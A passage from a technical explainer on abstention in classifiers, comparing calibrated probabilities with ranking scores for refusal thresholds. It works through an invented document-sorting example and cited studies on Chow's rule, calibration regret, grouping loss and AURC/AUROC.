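# Confidence scores for abstention: when a threshold needs calibrated probabilities and when an uncalibrated score is enough

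## What a confidence score is and how a refusal threshold uses it

Classifiers, face-matching systems and language models normally return an answer for every input, even when they are likely to be wrong. A system that can abstain may instead decline to answer, and may pass the case to a person or another system. Other names for abstention include selective prediction, selective classification and classification with a reject option. The usual method gives each answer a number, called the confidence score, and the system answers only if the score reaches a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) traces this method to work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

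Abstaining makes sense where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Mao and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a mistake can endanger the patient, while abstaining typically leads to some extra laboratory tests. A bank's spoken-dialogue system that misinterprets a customer's request may cancel a credit card, whereas abstaining passes the call to a human operator. A declined answer can still be useful. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from mass spectra, an expert may consider it as a lower-confidence candidate.

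A confidence score of 0.9 may be an estimate that the answer has a 90% chance of being right, or it may mean only that the answer is more likely to be right than one that scored 0.8. Some refusal rules need the probability, while others work just as well with only the ranking, so anyone who sets a threshold has to know which kind of score the system produces.

### The refusal rule

A system that can abstain has three parts, in the description that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give: a classifier that makes the prediction, a function that gives each prediction a confidence score, and a threshold. Write f(x) for the prediction on a case x, s(x) for its score and τ (the Greek letter tau) for the threshold. The rule is then:

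- if s(x) ≥ τ, answer f(x);
- if s(x) < τ, abstain.

The score often comes from the classifier itself. The last layer of a neural network commonly produces one positive "softmax" value per class, and these values add up to 1. The largest value can serve as the score, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls the softmax response. The paper compares it with another score for the same networks, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats a large spread in the outputs as low confidence.

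Published versions of the rule differ in notation and direction. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, a higher score means a higher chance of error, so the classifier answers when the score is at or below the threshold. Rabanser (2025) uses the same direction in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Using such a score in the rule above would make the classifier answer the most doubtful cases and refuse the safest ones.

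Mao and colleagues cite an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that, even in simple cases, there may be no threshold that achieves the desired result unless the predictor is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest attainable error. Their alternative is to train a second function alongside the predictor and use it to decide when to abstain. Thresholding takes much less work, because Geifman and El-Yaniv start from an already trained network and choose only the cut-off.

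### Coverage and two kinds of error

In this invented example, a classifier sorts incoming documents by type, and its operators test it on 1,000 labelled cases, which are documents whose correct type they already know. The raw score is the number the classifier outputs before anyone adjusts it. To keep the arithmetic short, the scores take only five values, which divide the cases into five bands.

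| Band | Raw score | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| B | 0.90 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |
| C | 0.80 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| D | 0.65 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| E | 0.45 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 76% |

Suppose the operators set the threshold at 0.90. The classifier then answers bands A and B and abstains on the rest, and three figures describe the result:

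- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that the system answers: 600 / 1,000 = 60%.
- **Error among answered cases** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given: 50 / 600 = 8.3%. The literature calls it selective risk.
- **Joint error** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all cases, including those on which the system abstained: 50 / 1,000 = 5.0%. Traub and colleagues call it generalized risk.

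Joint error equals coverage times error among answered cases, here 0.60 × 0.083, or about 5.0%. This is the chance that a submitted document will get a wrong answer, before we know whether the classifier will answer. Once the classifier has answered, the chance that its answer is wrong is 8.3%.

Error among answered cases and joint error are easy to confuse. If the operators raise the threshold to 0.97, only band A remains. Coverage falls to 40%, error among answered cases to 5.0% and joint error to 2.0%. A promise of "5% error" therefore fits both thresholds, as a share of answered cases at 0.97 and as a share of all cases at the lower threshold, although the system answers 50% more documents at the lower one.

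Traub and colleagues suggest that a clinic could use error among answered cases to tell a patient how risky an accepted prediction is, but this rate is an average over every case above the threshold. In the example it is 8.3%, while a document in band B, just at the threshold, has a 15% chance of a wrong answer. Joint error leaves out whatever happens after abstention. Of the 400 documents in bands C, D and E, the classifier would have got 190 wrong and 210 right. If a clerk takes them over, the clerk's mistakes add to the 5.0%.

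Raising the threshold can only lower joint error or leave it unchanged, since the system gives fewer answers. A system that never answers has a joint error of zero, so joint error means little without coverage. Error among answered cases falls only if the score ranks the likely mistakes lowest, and it has no value when the system answers nothing, because the denominator is zero. *ShiftGuard* leaves it undefined in that case, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set the accuracy of an empty set of answers to zero by convention. The choice matters when a program searches for a threshold, because a program that records an error of zero for a system that never answers may pick that system as the best one.

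Abstaining can greatly reduce an image classifier's error rate on the images it answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) used the softmax response on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of images when it answered all of them and on about 6% when it answered only the half with the highest scores. The choice of score also matters. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores using the same classifier, which answered 60% of the images in each case. The error rate was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout, because the two scores ranked the images differently.

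"Coverage" has a second meaning in related work on systems that return a set of possible labels instead of one. There, set coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right label. The procedure in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) involves both kinds of coverage, with one threshold determining which cases the system accepts and another determining the size of the label set for each accepted case. A system could have 60% coverage and 90% set coverage at once.

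### Four numbers that go by the name of confidence

A confidence score is a **calibrated probability** if a fraction t of the answers with score t are right, so 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right. Rabanser and Papernot write this condition as Pr(Y = ŷ(X) | s(X) = t) = t for every t from 0 to 1, where s(X) is the score, ŷ(X) is the predicted label and Y is the true one. The probability describes the group of cases that share a score, and some cases in that group may be much harder than others.

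With a **ranking score**, only the order has meaning. A score of 0.9 marks an answer as more likely to be right than one at 0.8, but it doesn't give the probability that the answer is right. Softmax values are ranking scores until someone calibrates them. Geifman and colleagues suspect that people have used them as confidence estimates for so long because they look like probabilities, being positive and adding up to 1.

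A **similarity score** measures how alike two items are by the system's own metric. The items may be two face images or two text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent passages of text. A score of 0.9 means that the two items are close by that metric, not that there is a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of true matches among the pairs the system compares.

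A **conformal p-value** compares a new case with a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. Each case has a conformity score that measures how typical it looks, and the p-value is the rank of the new case's score among the calibration scores, expressed as a fraction. A p-value of 0.9 means that the case looks at least as typical as about 90% of the calibration cases. A classifier can compute a p-value for each candidate label, and two rival labels may both get 0.9. These p-values can't be the probabilities that each label is right, because those can't add up to more than 1 when only one label can be right.

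The raw scores in the document example are ranking scores. They order the bands correctly, since the share of right answers falls steadily from band A to band E. As probabilities, they are too high in every band, by 2 percentage points in A and by 15 in both D and E.

### Why calibration and ranking are separate properties

Suppose the operators discarded the raw scores and gave every document a score of 0.76, the classifier's overall accuracy. This score is perfectly calibrated, since the classifier is right on 760 of the 1,000 documents. But it is useless for abstention, because the classifier would answer every document at any threshold up to 0.76, with 24% error, and none at a higher threshold.

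Something close to this happens in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) evaluates probes, which are small classifiers used here to flag a type of conflict in a language model's stored knowledge. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.02 on average. But the chance that a randomly picked conflict scored higher than a randomly picked non-conflict was only 0.47 to 0.66 across models, where guessing gives 0.5. Such conflicts were rare, and a probe can be well calibrated on a rare event by giving nearly every case a low score.

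Conversely, a poorly calibrated score can still work just as well with a threshold. If we divide every raw score in the table by ten, Band A scores 0.097, which is far too low as a probability because 95% of its answers are right. But a threshold of 0.09 now selects the same 600 documents that 0.90 selected before, with the same 50 errors. *COVER* (2026), a study of automatic sleep staging, gives the general rule that a strictly increasing change of scale keeps the cases in the same order, so thresholds can still select the same groups of cases.

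However, the threshold must change when the scores are rescaled. If the operators replace each raw score with the share of correct answers in its band, band A scores 0.95 and band B scores 0.85. If the threshold stays at 0.90, only band A passes, and coverage drops from 60% to 40% even though the classifier and the documents are the same. To keep answering both bands, the operators must lower the threshold to 0.85.

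If a score is calibrated, cases scored 0.9 are by definition right more often than cases scored 0.8, so a higher score always means higher accuracy. But a calibrated score can still fail to separate easy cases from hard ones by giving them the same value, as the constant score of 0.76 does.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two confidence signals in small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions: the confidence a model states in words, converted to a probability, and the agreement among ten answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy, at 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how strongly accuracy differs between groups with different scores. The models were right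 on 28% of the questions, and stated confidence stayed mostly near that figure, so its calibration error was low but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. In a larger comparison, on question sets that differed between the signals, the calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, so the calibration advantage of stated confidence is uncertain. Still, a developer who had looked only at calibration error on these questions would have missed the better signal for abstention. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

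Rescaling the scores is therefore the wrong fix for an operator who wants fewer errors at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant before the softmax step, on CIFAR-100. It consistently reduced calibration error but hardly narrowed the gap between the classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage and the accuracy that a perfect ordering of the cases would give. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed that gap the most, because averaging changes the order of the cases.

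## Deciding whether the threshold needs a probability

An operator can calculate a refusal threshold from how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. This threshold is a probability, such as 0.8, so the scores compared with it must also be probabilities. Alternatively, the operator can try several thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the best result. That works with any score that ranks the cases well, whatever its scale.

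### Changing the scale of a score

Dividing every raw score and the threshold by ten left the answered documents unchanged. The same holds for any strictly increasing function g, one where g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. If the operators replace every score s(x) with g(s(x)) and the threshold τ with g(τ), then g(s(x)) ≥ g(τ) exactly when s(x) ≥ τ, so the system answers the same cases and makes the same mistakes.

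Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrated the probabilities that a language model gives to the pieces of text in its own response. Averaged over 36 pairings of a model with a question set, calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.069, while the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647. A strictly increasing map would not have changed that chance at all, but Zollo and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a step function and gives all cases on the same step the same score. If bands B and C of the document example fell on the same step, no threshold could separate them.

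Temperature scaling can also reorder cases by top probability, because the new top probability depends on the other classes as well as on the old top probability. For example, one case might have class probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 changes their top probabilities to 0.47 and 0.52, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot cite work in which such reordering slightly improved selective classification.

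### Rules that fix coverage or an error rate

If a clerk has time for 400 of every 1,000 documents, the operators sort the documents by score and let the classifier answer the 600 with the highest scores. They use only the order of the scores, not their values.

A limit on error works in a similar way when the operators have labelled cases. Suppose they allow at most 10% error among answered cases. They lower the threshold step by step and count the mistakes. With bands A and B the error is 8.3%, and adding band C raises it to 95 / 750 = 12.7%, so they stop after band B. They would stop at the same point with raw or calibrated scores. With either kind of score, the error rate on new documents may differ from the rate on the labelled cases.

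In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that one form of rule is optimal for three goals: the lowest expected cost, the highest coverage within a limit on error among answered cases, and the lowest error among answered cases at a required coverage. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and may need to choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. To cover exactly half of the documents, for example, the classifier would answer all of band A and a random half of band B, with an expected 35 errors in 500 answers, or 7.0%. Any score that ranks cases by their true chance of error is enough to build this rule.

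The operators have to find the cut-off for a fixed coverage or error rate from data, because it depends on the cases the system receives. They can calculate the cut-off for the lowest expected cost from the costs alone.

### Chow's rule

The loss-based rule goes back to Chow's 1970 paper. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of W and an abstention has a loss of R, and let p be the probability that the answer is right.

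- Answering has an expected cost of p × 0 + (1 − p) × W = (1 − p)W.
- Abstaining costs R.

Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when (1 − p)W ≤ R. Dividing by W and rearranging gives the rule:

**Answer when p ≥ 1 − R/W.**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an abstention costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.8. If an abstention costs at least as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero or below and the system should always answer.

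Some tests of language models express the same rule as a scoring scheme. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the chosen threshold. The expected score of answering is then zero or more exactly when p ≥ t. At t = 0.8, one wrong answer cancels out four correct ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one, where τ is the threshold. This is the first scheme multiplied by 1 − t, and the expected score of answering is p − τ. The paper points out that such a scheme rewards a model for abstaining when it should, but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

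Chow's formula doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't correct for a score that is too high or too low. For a single fixed threshold, however, the score only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

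### The costs in the document example

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of W = 10 and an abstention a penalty of R = 2. Chow's rule then gives a threshold of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The calibrated score of each band is its share of correct answers: 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The table shows the total penalty for all 1,000 documents with R = 2 and with R = 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.6.

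| Cost of an abstention | Score and threshold | Bands answered | Cost of wrong answers | Cost of abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Raw, 0.80 | A, B, C | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |
| 2 | Calibrated, 0.80 | A, B | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 2 | Raw, 0.90 | A, B | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 4 | Raw, 0.60 | A, B, C, D | 1,700 | 400 | 2,100 |
| 4 | Calibrated, 0.60 | A, B, C | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
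| 4 | Raw, 0.90 | A, B | 500 | 1,600 | 2,100 |

With R = 2, the raw scores lead the system to answer in band C when it should abstain. The band's raw score of 0.80 just reaches the threshold, but only 70% of its answers are right, so the average loss is 3 for answering and 2 for abstaining. Calibrating the scores makes the system abstain in band C, which lowers the total loss by 150. Raising the raw threshold to 0.90 has the same effect.

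When the abstention cost rises to 4, perhaps because clerks have become harder to hire, operators with calibrated scores only have to recalculate their threshold. The new threshold of 0.6 accepts band C again, for a total cost of 1,950. Operators who apply 0.6 to raw scores also accept band D, where half the answers are wrong, for a total cost of 2,100. Keeping the old raw threshold of 0.90 also results in a total cost of 2,100, because the classifier abstains too often. A raw threshold of 0.80 would reduce the total to 1,950, but the operators must go back to the labelled documents to find it.

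Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, found a similar gap between calculated and tested thresholds on real support tickets. Each classifier sent a ticket to one of eight queues or passed it to a person. The illustrative costs were 0 for a correct queue, 1 for passing the ticket to a person and 5 for a wrong queue, so Chow's rule again gives a threshold of 0.80. Gupta tried five thresholds on 4,784 labelled tickets, and a raw threshold of 0.60 gave the lowest average cost for a logistic regression classifier. On another 9,567 tickets, the average cost was 0.472 at that threshold, 0.556 at a raw threshold of 0.80 and 0.763 with no abstention.

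Unlike the scores in the document example, these raw scores were too low. Gupta's figures for coverage and accuracy imply that the classifier was right on about 85% of the tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70. A raw threshold of 0.80 therefore sent people many tickets that the classifier could have routed at a lower expected cost.

At the same costs, the best raw threshold was 0.60 for a random forest, 0.70 for a support vector machine and 0.90 for DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained on the tickets. An operator who switched classifiers but kept the threshold could lose much of the benefit.

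Gupta also varied the costs for the logistic regression classifier and searched a finer grid of thresholds. When Chow's rule gave thresholds of 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the search selected raw thresholds of 0.55, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.79 respectively. Three pairs of costs with the same ratio (0.5 and 5, 1 and 10, and 2 and 20) all led to 0.71, which fits the formula because its threshold depends only on the ratio. These matched raw scores and probabilities already form a rough calibration map.

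### Recalibrating the score or moving the threshold

In the document example, calibrating the scores and moving the raw threshold lead to the same cost. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) works out when this holds in general. The paper covers choices between two actions based on a classifier's estimate of an event's probability. In abstention, the actions are answering and abstaining, and the event is that the answer is right. With the costs used here, the paper's formula for the best threshold on the true probability, t\*, reduces to 1 − R/W.

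Let c(p) be the share of right answers among cases with raw score p. Plotted against p, this is the calibration curve. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that no rule that uses the score alone can do better than replacing p with c(p) and answering when c(p) ≥ t\*. They call the extra cost of using the raw score its calibration regret. For each case with raw score p, the regret is:

- W × |c(p) − t\*| if the raw and the recalibrated score lead to different decisions;
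- zero if they lead to the same decision.

In band C, with R = 2, that is 10 × |0.70 − 0.80| = 1 per document, or 150 in all, the difference between 1,450 and 1,300. The raw scores of the other four bands are also too high, but they add nothing to this total because they fall on the correct side of 0.8.

A shifted raw threshold does equally well if the calibration curve never falls as the raw score rises. The operators set the threshold at the lowest raw score at which c(p) reaches t\*, which in the example is 0.90. They need labelled cases to find that point, just as they would to recalibrate, so this saves no labelling.

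If the curve does fall somewhere, recalibration has an advantage. Suppose bands B and C swapped their shares of right answers, so that the classifier was right on 70% of documents with a raw score of 0.90 and on 85% of those with 0.80. After recalibration, it would answer bands A and C and abstain on band B. No single raw threshold can do that, since any threshold low enough to include 0.80 also includes 0.90.

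Perez-Lebel and colleagues also proved that a score has zero calibration regret at every possible threshold only if it is calibrated. If a raw score differs from the true share of right answers, a threshold halfway between them leads to the wrong decision. Band B has a raw score of 0.90 and a true share of 0.85, which does no harm at a threshold of 0.8. But if an abstention cost 1.25, the threshold would be 0.875. The classifier would still answer band B, at an average cost of 1.50 per document, even though abstaining would cost less. An operator who expects the costs to change therefore needs calibrated scores.

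### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also measure how much the chance of being right varies among cases with the same score. They call this the **grouping loss**. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among those cases.

Suppose that band B, where the classifier is right on 85% of 200 documents, consists of 100 typed documents and 100 blurred scans. The classifier is right on 97% of the typed documents and 73% of the scans. Its calibrated score of 0.85 is correct for the band as a whole, and at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier answers all 200 documents, making 30 mistakes at a total cost of 300. A system that could tell the two groups apart would answer the typed documents, with 3 mistakes, and abstain on the scans. That would cost 30 for the mistakes and 200 for the abstentions, or 230 in total. The difference of 70 is the grouping regret. Neither a better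 calibration map nor a different threshold can remove it, because all 200 documents have the same score.

A large grouping loss doesn't always raise the cost. If the classifier were right on 90% of the typed documents and 80% of the scans, answering both groups would be the best decision anyway. The cost depends on how many cases have a true probability on the other side of the threshold from their average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore give a lower and an upper bound on the regret. For one score with calibrated value c and grouping loss GL, the regret per case is:

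- at least W × (GL − V), or zero if that is negative, where V is (1 − c)(c − t\*) when c ≥ t\* and c(t\* − c) when c is lower;
- at most (W/2) × (√(GL + (c − t\*)²) − |c − t\*|).

For the typed documents and scans, each group lies 0.12 from the average, so the grouping loss (GL) is 0.12² = 0.0144. The bounds on the regret for the 200 documents are about 14 and 80, and the actual regret is 70. Grouping loss matters most when the calibrated score is close to the threshold, because even a small spread then puts some cases on the wrong side.

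### How often recalibration pays

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas on hate-speech detection, where a platform must weigh missed hate speech against wrongly flagged posts. They used six trained language classifiers, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, each representing a different weighting of the two errors. They applied five recalibration methods and four methods that also use information about the text, such as retraining the last layer of the network.

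The estimated calibration regret predicted well how much a classifier would gain from recalibration by isotonic regression, with an r² of 0.88 (1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 none). The usual measures of calibration error predicted the gain very poorly. A classifier can have a large calibration error and lose nothing at the threshold in use, as the document classifier does in four of its five bands.

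The estimated grouping regret predicted the further gain from the four methods that use the text with an r² of about 0.5, while calibration error and standard measures of model performance reached at most 0.1. The sum of grouping regret and calibration regret predicted the whole gain from retraining the last layer with an r² of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for calibration regret alone.

More elaborate recalibration methods did not improve on isotonic regression, which was also at least ten times faster than the others. Retraining the last layer and combining the classifier with a second model brought larger gains, but one version of the second model took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

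The classifiers in these experiments decided whether to flag a post, not whether to abstain. The theory covers both decisions, but the size of the gains may differ. For abstention too, an operator should first check whether the raw and calibrated scores lead to different decisions at the threshold, and then whether cases near the threshold form groups with different error rates. In the experiments, miscalibration was less likely to cause regret when the threshold was close to the overall frequency of the event, which for abstention is the system's overall accuracy.

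### Which kind of score each use needs

| Use of the score | Score needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a fixed share of cases | Ranking | Only the order decides which cases get an answer |
| Apply one fixed threshold, tested on labelled cases like those in use | Ranking | The test measures the error or cost directly |
| Take the threshold from costs, without testing it | Calibrated probability | Chow's rule compares the threshold with a true probability |
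| Apply costs that vary by case or over time | Calibrated probability | The threshold moves, and the score must be right wherever it goes |
| Compare or combine scores from several models or classes | Calibrated probability | The same raw score may stand for different chances |
| Use the score in a later calculation | Calibrated probability | The result depends on the size of the score |
| Show the score to a person as a chance of being right | Calibrated probability | The person will take the number at face value |

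Costs may differ between cases that arrive on the same day. Mao and colleagues define the cost of abstaining as c(x), which can depend on the case x, although they treat it as constant in most of their analysis. If a wrong answer costs 1, the threshold for each case is 1 − c(x). In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, each request comes with its own threshold, so it may be right to answer a question at 0.5 and abstain on the same question at 0.85. With a ranking score, the operators would need a tested raw threshold for every level a user might request, and together those thresholds would form a calibration map.

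**Several models or classes.** *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tests Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several options the user lists. A language model wrote and labelled the 1,065 test questions. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 0.947, but its accuracy was only 72.2%. On questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 0.633 and its accuracy was 68.7%. A confidence of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a different accuracy for each type of question.

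Khan and Misri looked for thresholds that would keep error among answered cases to 10%, choosing them on one part of the data and testing them on the rest.

| Method | Coverage | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on raw scores | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold on scores calibrated by question type | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A separate raw threshold for each question type | 45.4% | 10.3% |

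A single raw threshold high enough to exclude the overconfident answers to 12-option questions also excluded nearly everything else. Calibrating each question type separately rescales each type's scores differently, so it changes the order of the pooled questions while hardly changing the order within a type. Separate raw thresholds for each type achieve almost the same result for the same reason. Khan and Misri regard the choice between maintaining one threshold for the whole system and maintaining a table of thresholds as a practical one.

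Separate thresholds are enough only when each answer is accepted or rejected on its own. If two models give different answers and the system must pick the more reliable one, it has to compare their scores, so the scores must be on a common scale.

Scores need to be calibrated if later calculations treat them as probabilities. Suppose the operators want to predict how many wrong answers the classifier will give in bands A and B, so they add up one minus the score for every document. The raw scores give 400 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.10 = 32 mistakes, while the calibrated scores give 50, which is the true number. The raw scores rank the documents correctly, but a manager who used their total to plan corrections would plan for about a third too few.

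A clerk who sees "80%" beside a document in band C will expect two mistakes in ten. The actual rate is three in ten, so the clerk may check too few of these documents. If the operators can't calibrate the score, they can show a rank or a label such as "low confidence" instead of a percentage.

### Whether to calibrate in every case

Some researchers recommend calibration as a general rule. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite Van Calster and colleagues, who in 2019 stressed the need to assess calibration when doctors use estimated probabilities to make decisions. The case for calibration is strong in clinical prediction because several rows of the table apply. Whether to take a biopsy depends on the harms of an unnecessary operation and a delayed diagnosis, which patients may weigh differently. Doctors and patients are also likely to read the score as a probability.

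A more general argument for calibration is that it takes little extra work. An operator needs labelled cases to test a raw threshold anyway, and can use the same cases to fit a calibration map that still works when the costs change. Calibration can also show that a system shouldn't answer at all. In Gupta's study, one setting of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but was right on only 46% of them. Without calibration, these scores would have sent every ticket to a queue, at a cost of about 2.7 per ticket. After calibration, every ticket scored 0.48, below the threshold of 0.80, so they all went to a person at a cost of 1 each.

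The opposing view is that operators should test the decision itself. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The alternative it describes uses the ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the threshold moves and depends only on how the scores rank the cases. The operator picks the two points on the curve that minimise total cost, one for accepting a case as positive and one for accepting it as negative, and the classifier abstains on cases that fall between them. The paper cites studies in which this method did better than Chow's rule on real datasets.

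That result counts against using a classifier's own probabilities unchecked, as the raw threshold of 0.80 does in the document example. It is a weaker argument against recalibration, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues' proof requires only the share of right answers at each score, not the exact probability of each case. Operators have to estimate that share from a limited number of labelled cases, though, and the estimate may be poor at the threshold even when the average calibration error is low.

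If operators use one fixed threshold and their costs are stable, they can test the threshold directly and leave the scores uncalibrated. If they expect the costs to change, or if anyone will use the scores for something else, they should calibrate. In both cases they should measure the result on labelled cases that they used neither to fit the calibration map nor to choose the threshold. In Khan and Misri's test, the calibrated threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in all ten random splits of the data, by a small margin on average, and the separate raw thresholds exceeded it in six. Gupta's threshold searches did better than both always answering and always abstaining in 14 of 16 cost settings. In one of the other two, the chosen threshold cost 0.2% more on new tickets than sending every ticket to a queue.

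## Measuring how well a score ranks and how well it is calibrated

A score only has to rank the cases well if it is used with a fixed threshold that the operators have tested. It must also be calibrated if the threshold is calculated from the relative harm of wrong answers and abstentions. Ranking and calibration are separate properties, so each needs its own test on labelled cases.

### The risk-coverage curve

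A risk-coverage curve plots error among answered cases against coverage as the threshold moves. In the document example, lowering the threshold one band at a time gives five points. The last column shows the error under a perfect ordering, which would rank all 760 right answers above all 240 wrong ones.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Wrong / answered | Error among answered cases | Error with perfect ordering |
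|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 / 400 | 5.0% | 0% |
| A, B | 60% | 50 / 600 | 8.3% | 0% |
| A to C | 75% | 95 / 750 | 12.7% | 0% |
| A to D | 90% | 170 / 900 | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| A to E | 100% | 240 / 1,000 | 24.0% | 24.0% |

A better score can't always close the gap between the last two columns. Rabanser and Papernot proved that the gap is at most the sum of the randomness in the labels, the classifier's distance from the best possible classifier, and the score's ranking error. If some documents are so ambiguous that nobody could predict their type, no score can rank every mistake below every correct prediction.

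The **area under the risk-coverage curve** (AURC) is the average height of the curve. If R_k is the error among the k cases with the highest scores, and N is the number of cases, then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

A lower area is better, and the document classifier's area is 0.0954. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected error among answered cases when coverage is picked at random.

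AURC depends heavily on the classifier's overall accuracy, so Geifman and colleagues subtract the area that a perfect ordering would give. For a classifier with overall error rate r, that area is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). With r = 0.24 it is about 0.0315, which leaves an **excess AURC** of 0.064. Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that the excess area still depends on overall accuracy.

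**AUROC**, the area under the ROC curve, is here the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the usual formula, which counts a tie as half:

AUROC = Pr(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ Pr(C⁺ = C⁻),

where C⁺ is the score of a right answer and C⁻ the score of a wrong one. The document example has 760 × 240 = 182,400 such pairs. The right answer scores higher in 136,375 of them and ties in 25,150, so AUROC is 0.817. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

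AUROC suits scores that have no probability scale. For that reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to compare the confidence that language models state in words with the agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a handful of answers can take only a few values.

A program can distort AURC if it treats tied cases as if they had an order. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation did this, which added random noise to the curve. In the document example, if the file happened to list the right answers first within each band, AURC would fall from 0.095 to 0.063, although no threshold could use that order. *ShiftGuard* avoids the problem by using the expected error under a random order within each group of ties, and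 the figure of 0.0954 was calculated the same way.

### Where the summaries disagree

Suppose the operators consider a second score for the same classifier, one with only two values. The high value goes to 800 documents, of which the classifier gets 72 wrong, and the low value goes to the other 200, of which it gets 168 wrong. If a coverage level includes only some of the documents with the same score, the system chooses among them at random.

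| Measure | Five-band score | Two-value score |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 40% coverage | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Error at 60% coverage | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Error at 80% coverage | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.817 | 0.829 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The two-value score has a better AUROC than the five-band score but a worse AURC, and the choice between them depends on how many documents clerks can handle. The operators should keep the five-band score if clerks can handle 400 of every 1,000 documents. If clerks can handle only 200, the operators should switch to the two-value score, which would cut wrong answers from 120 to 72.

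The summaries disagree because they weight mistakes differently. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of AURC that gives a wrong answer a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with the same or a lower score. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69 and one that outranks 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can decide a comparison.

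Traub and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. Four of the better-ranking method's 446 mistakes were near the top of its ranking, and they raised the curve at coverages up to about 27%. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

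Their alternative, AUGRC, averages joint error instead of error among answered cases. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

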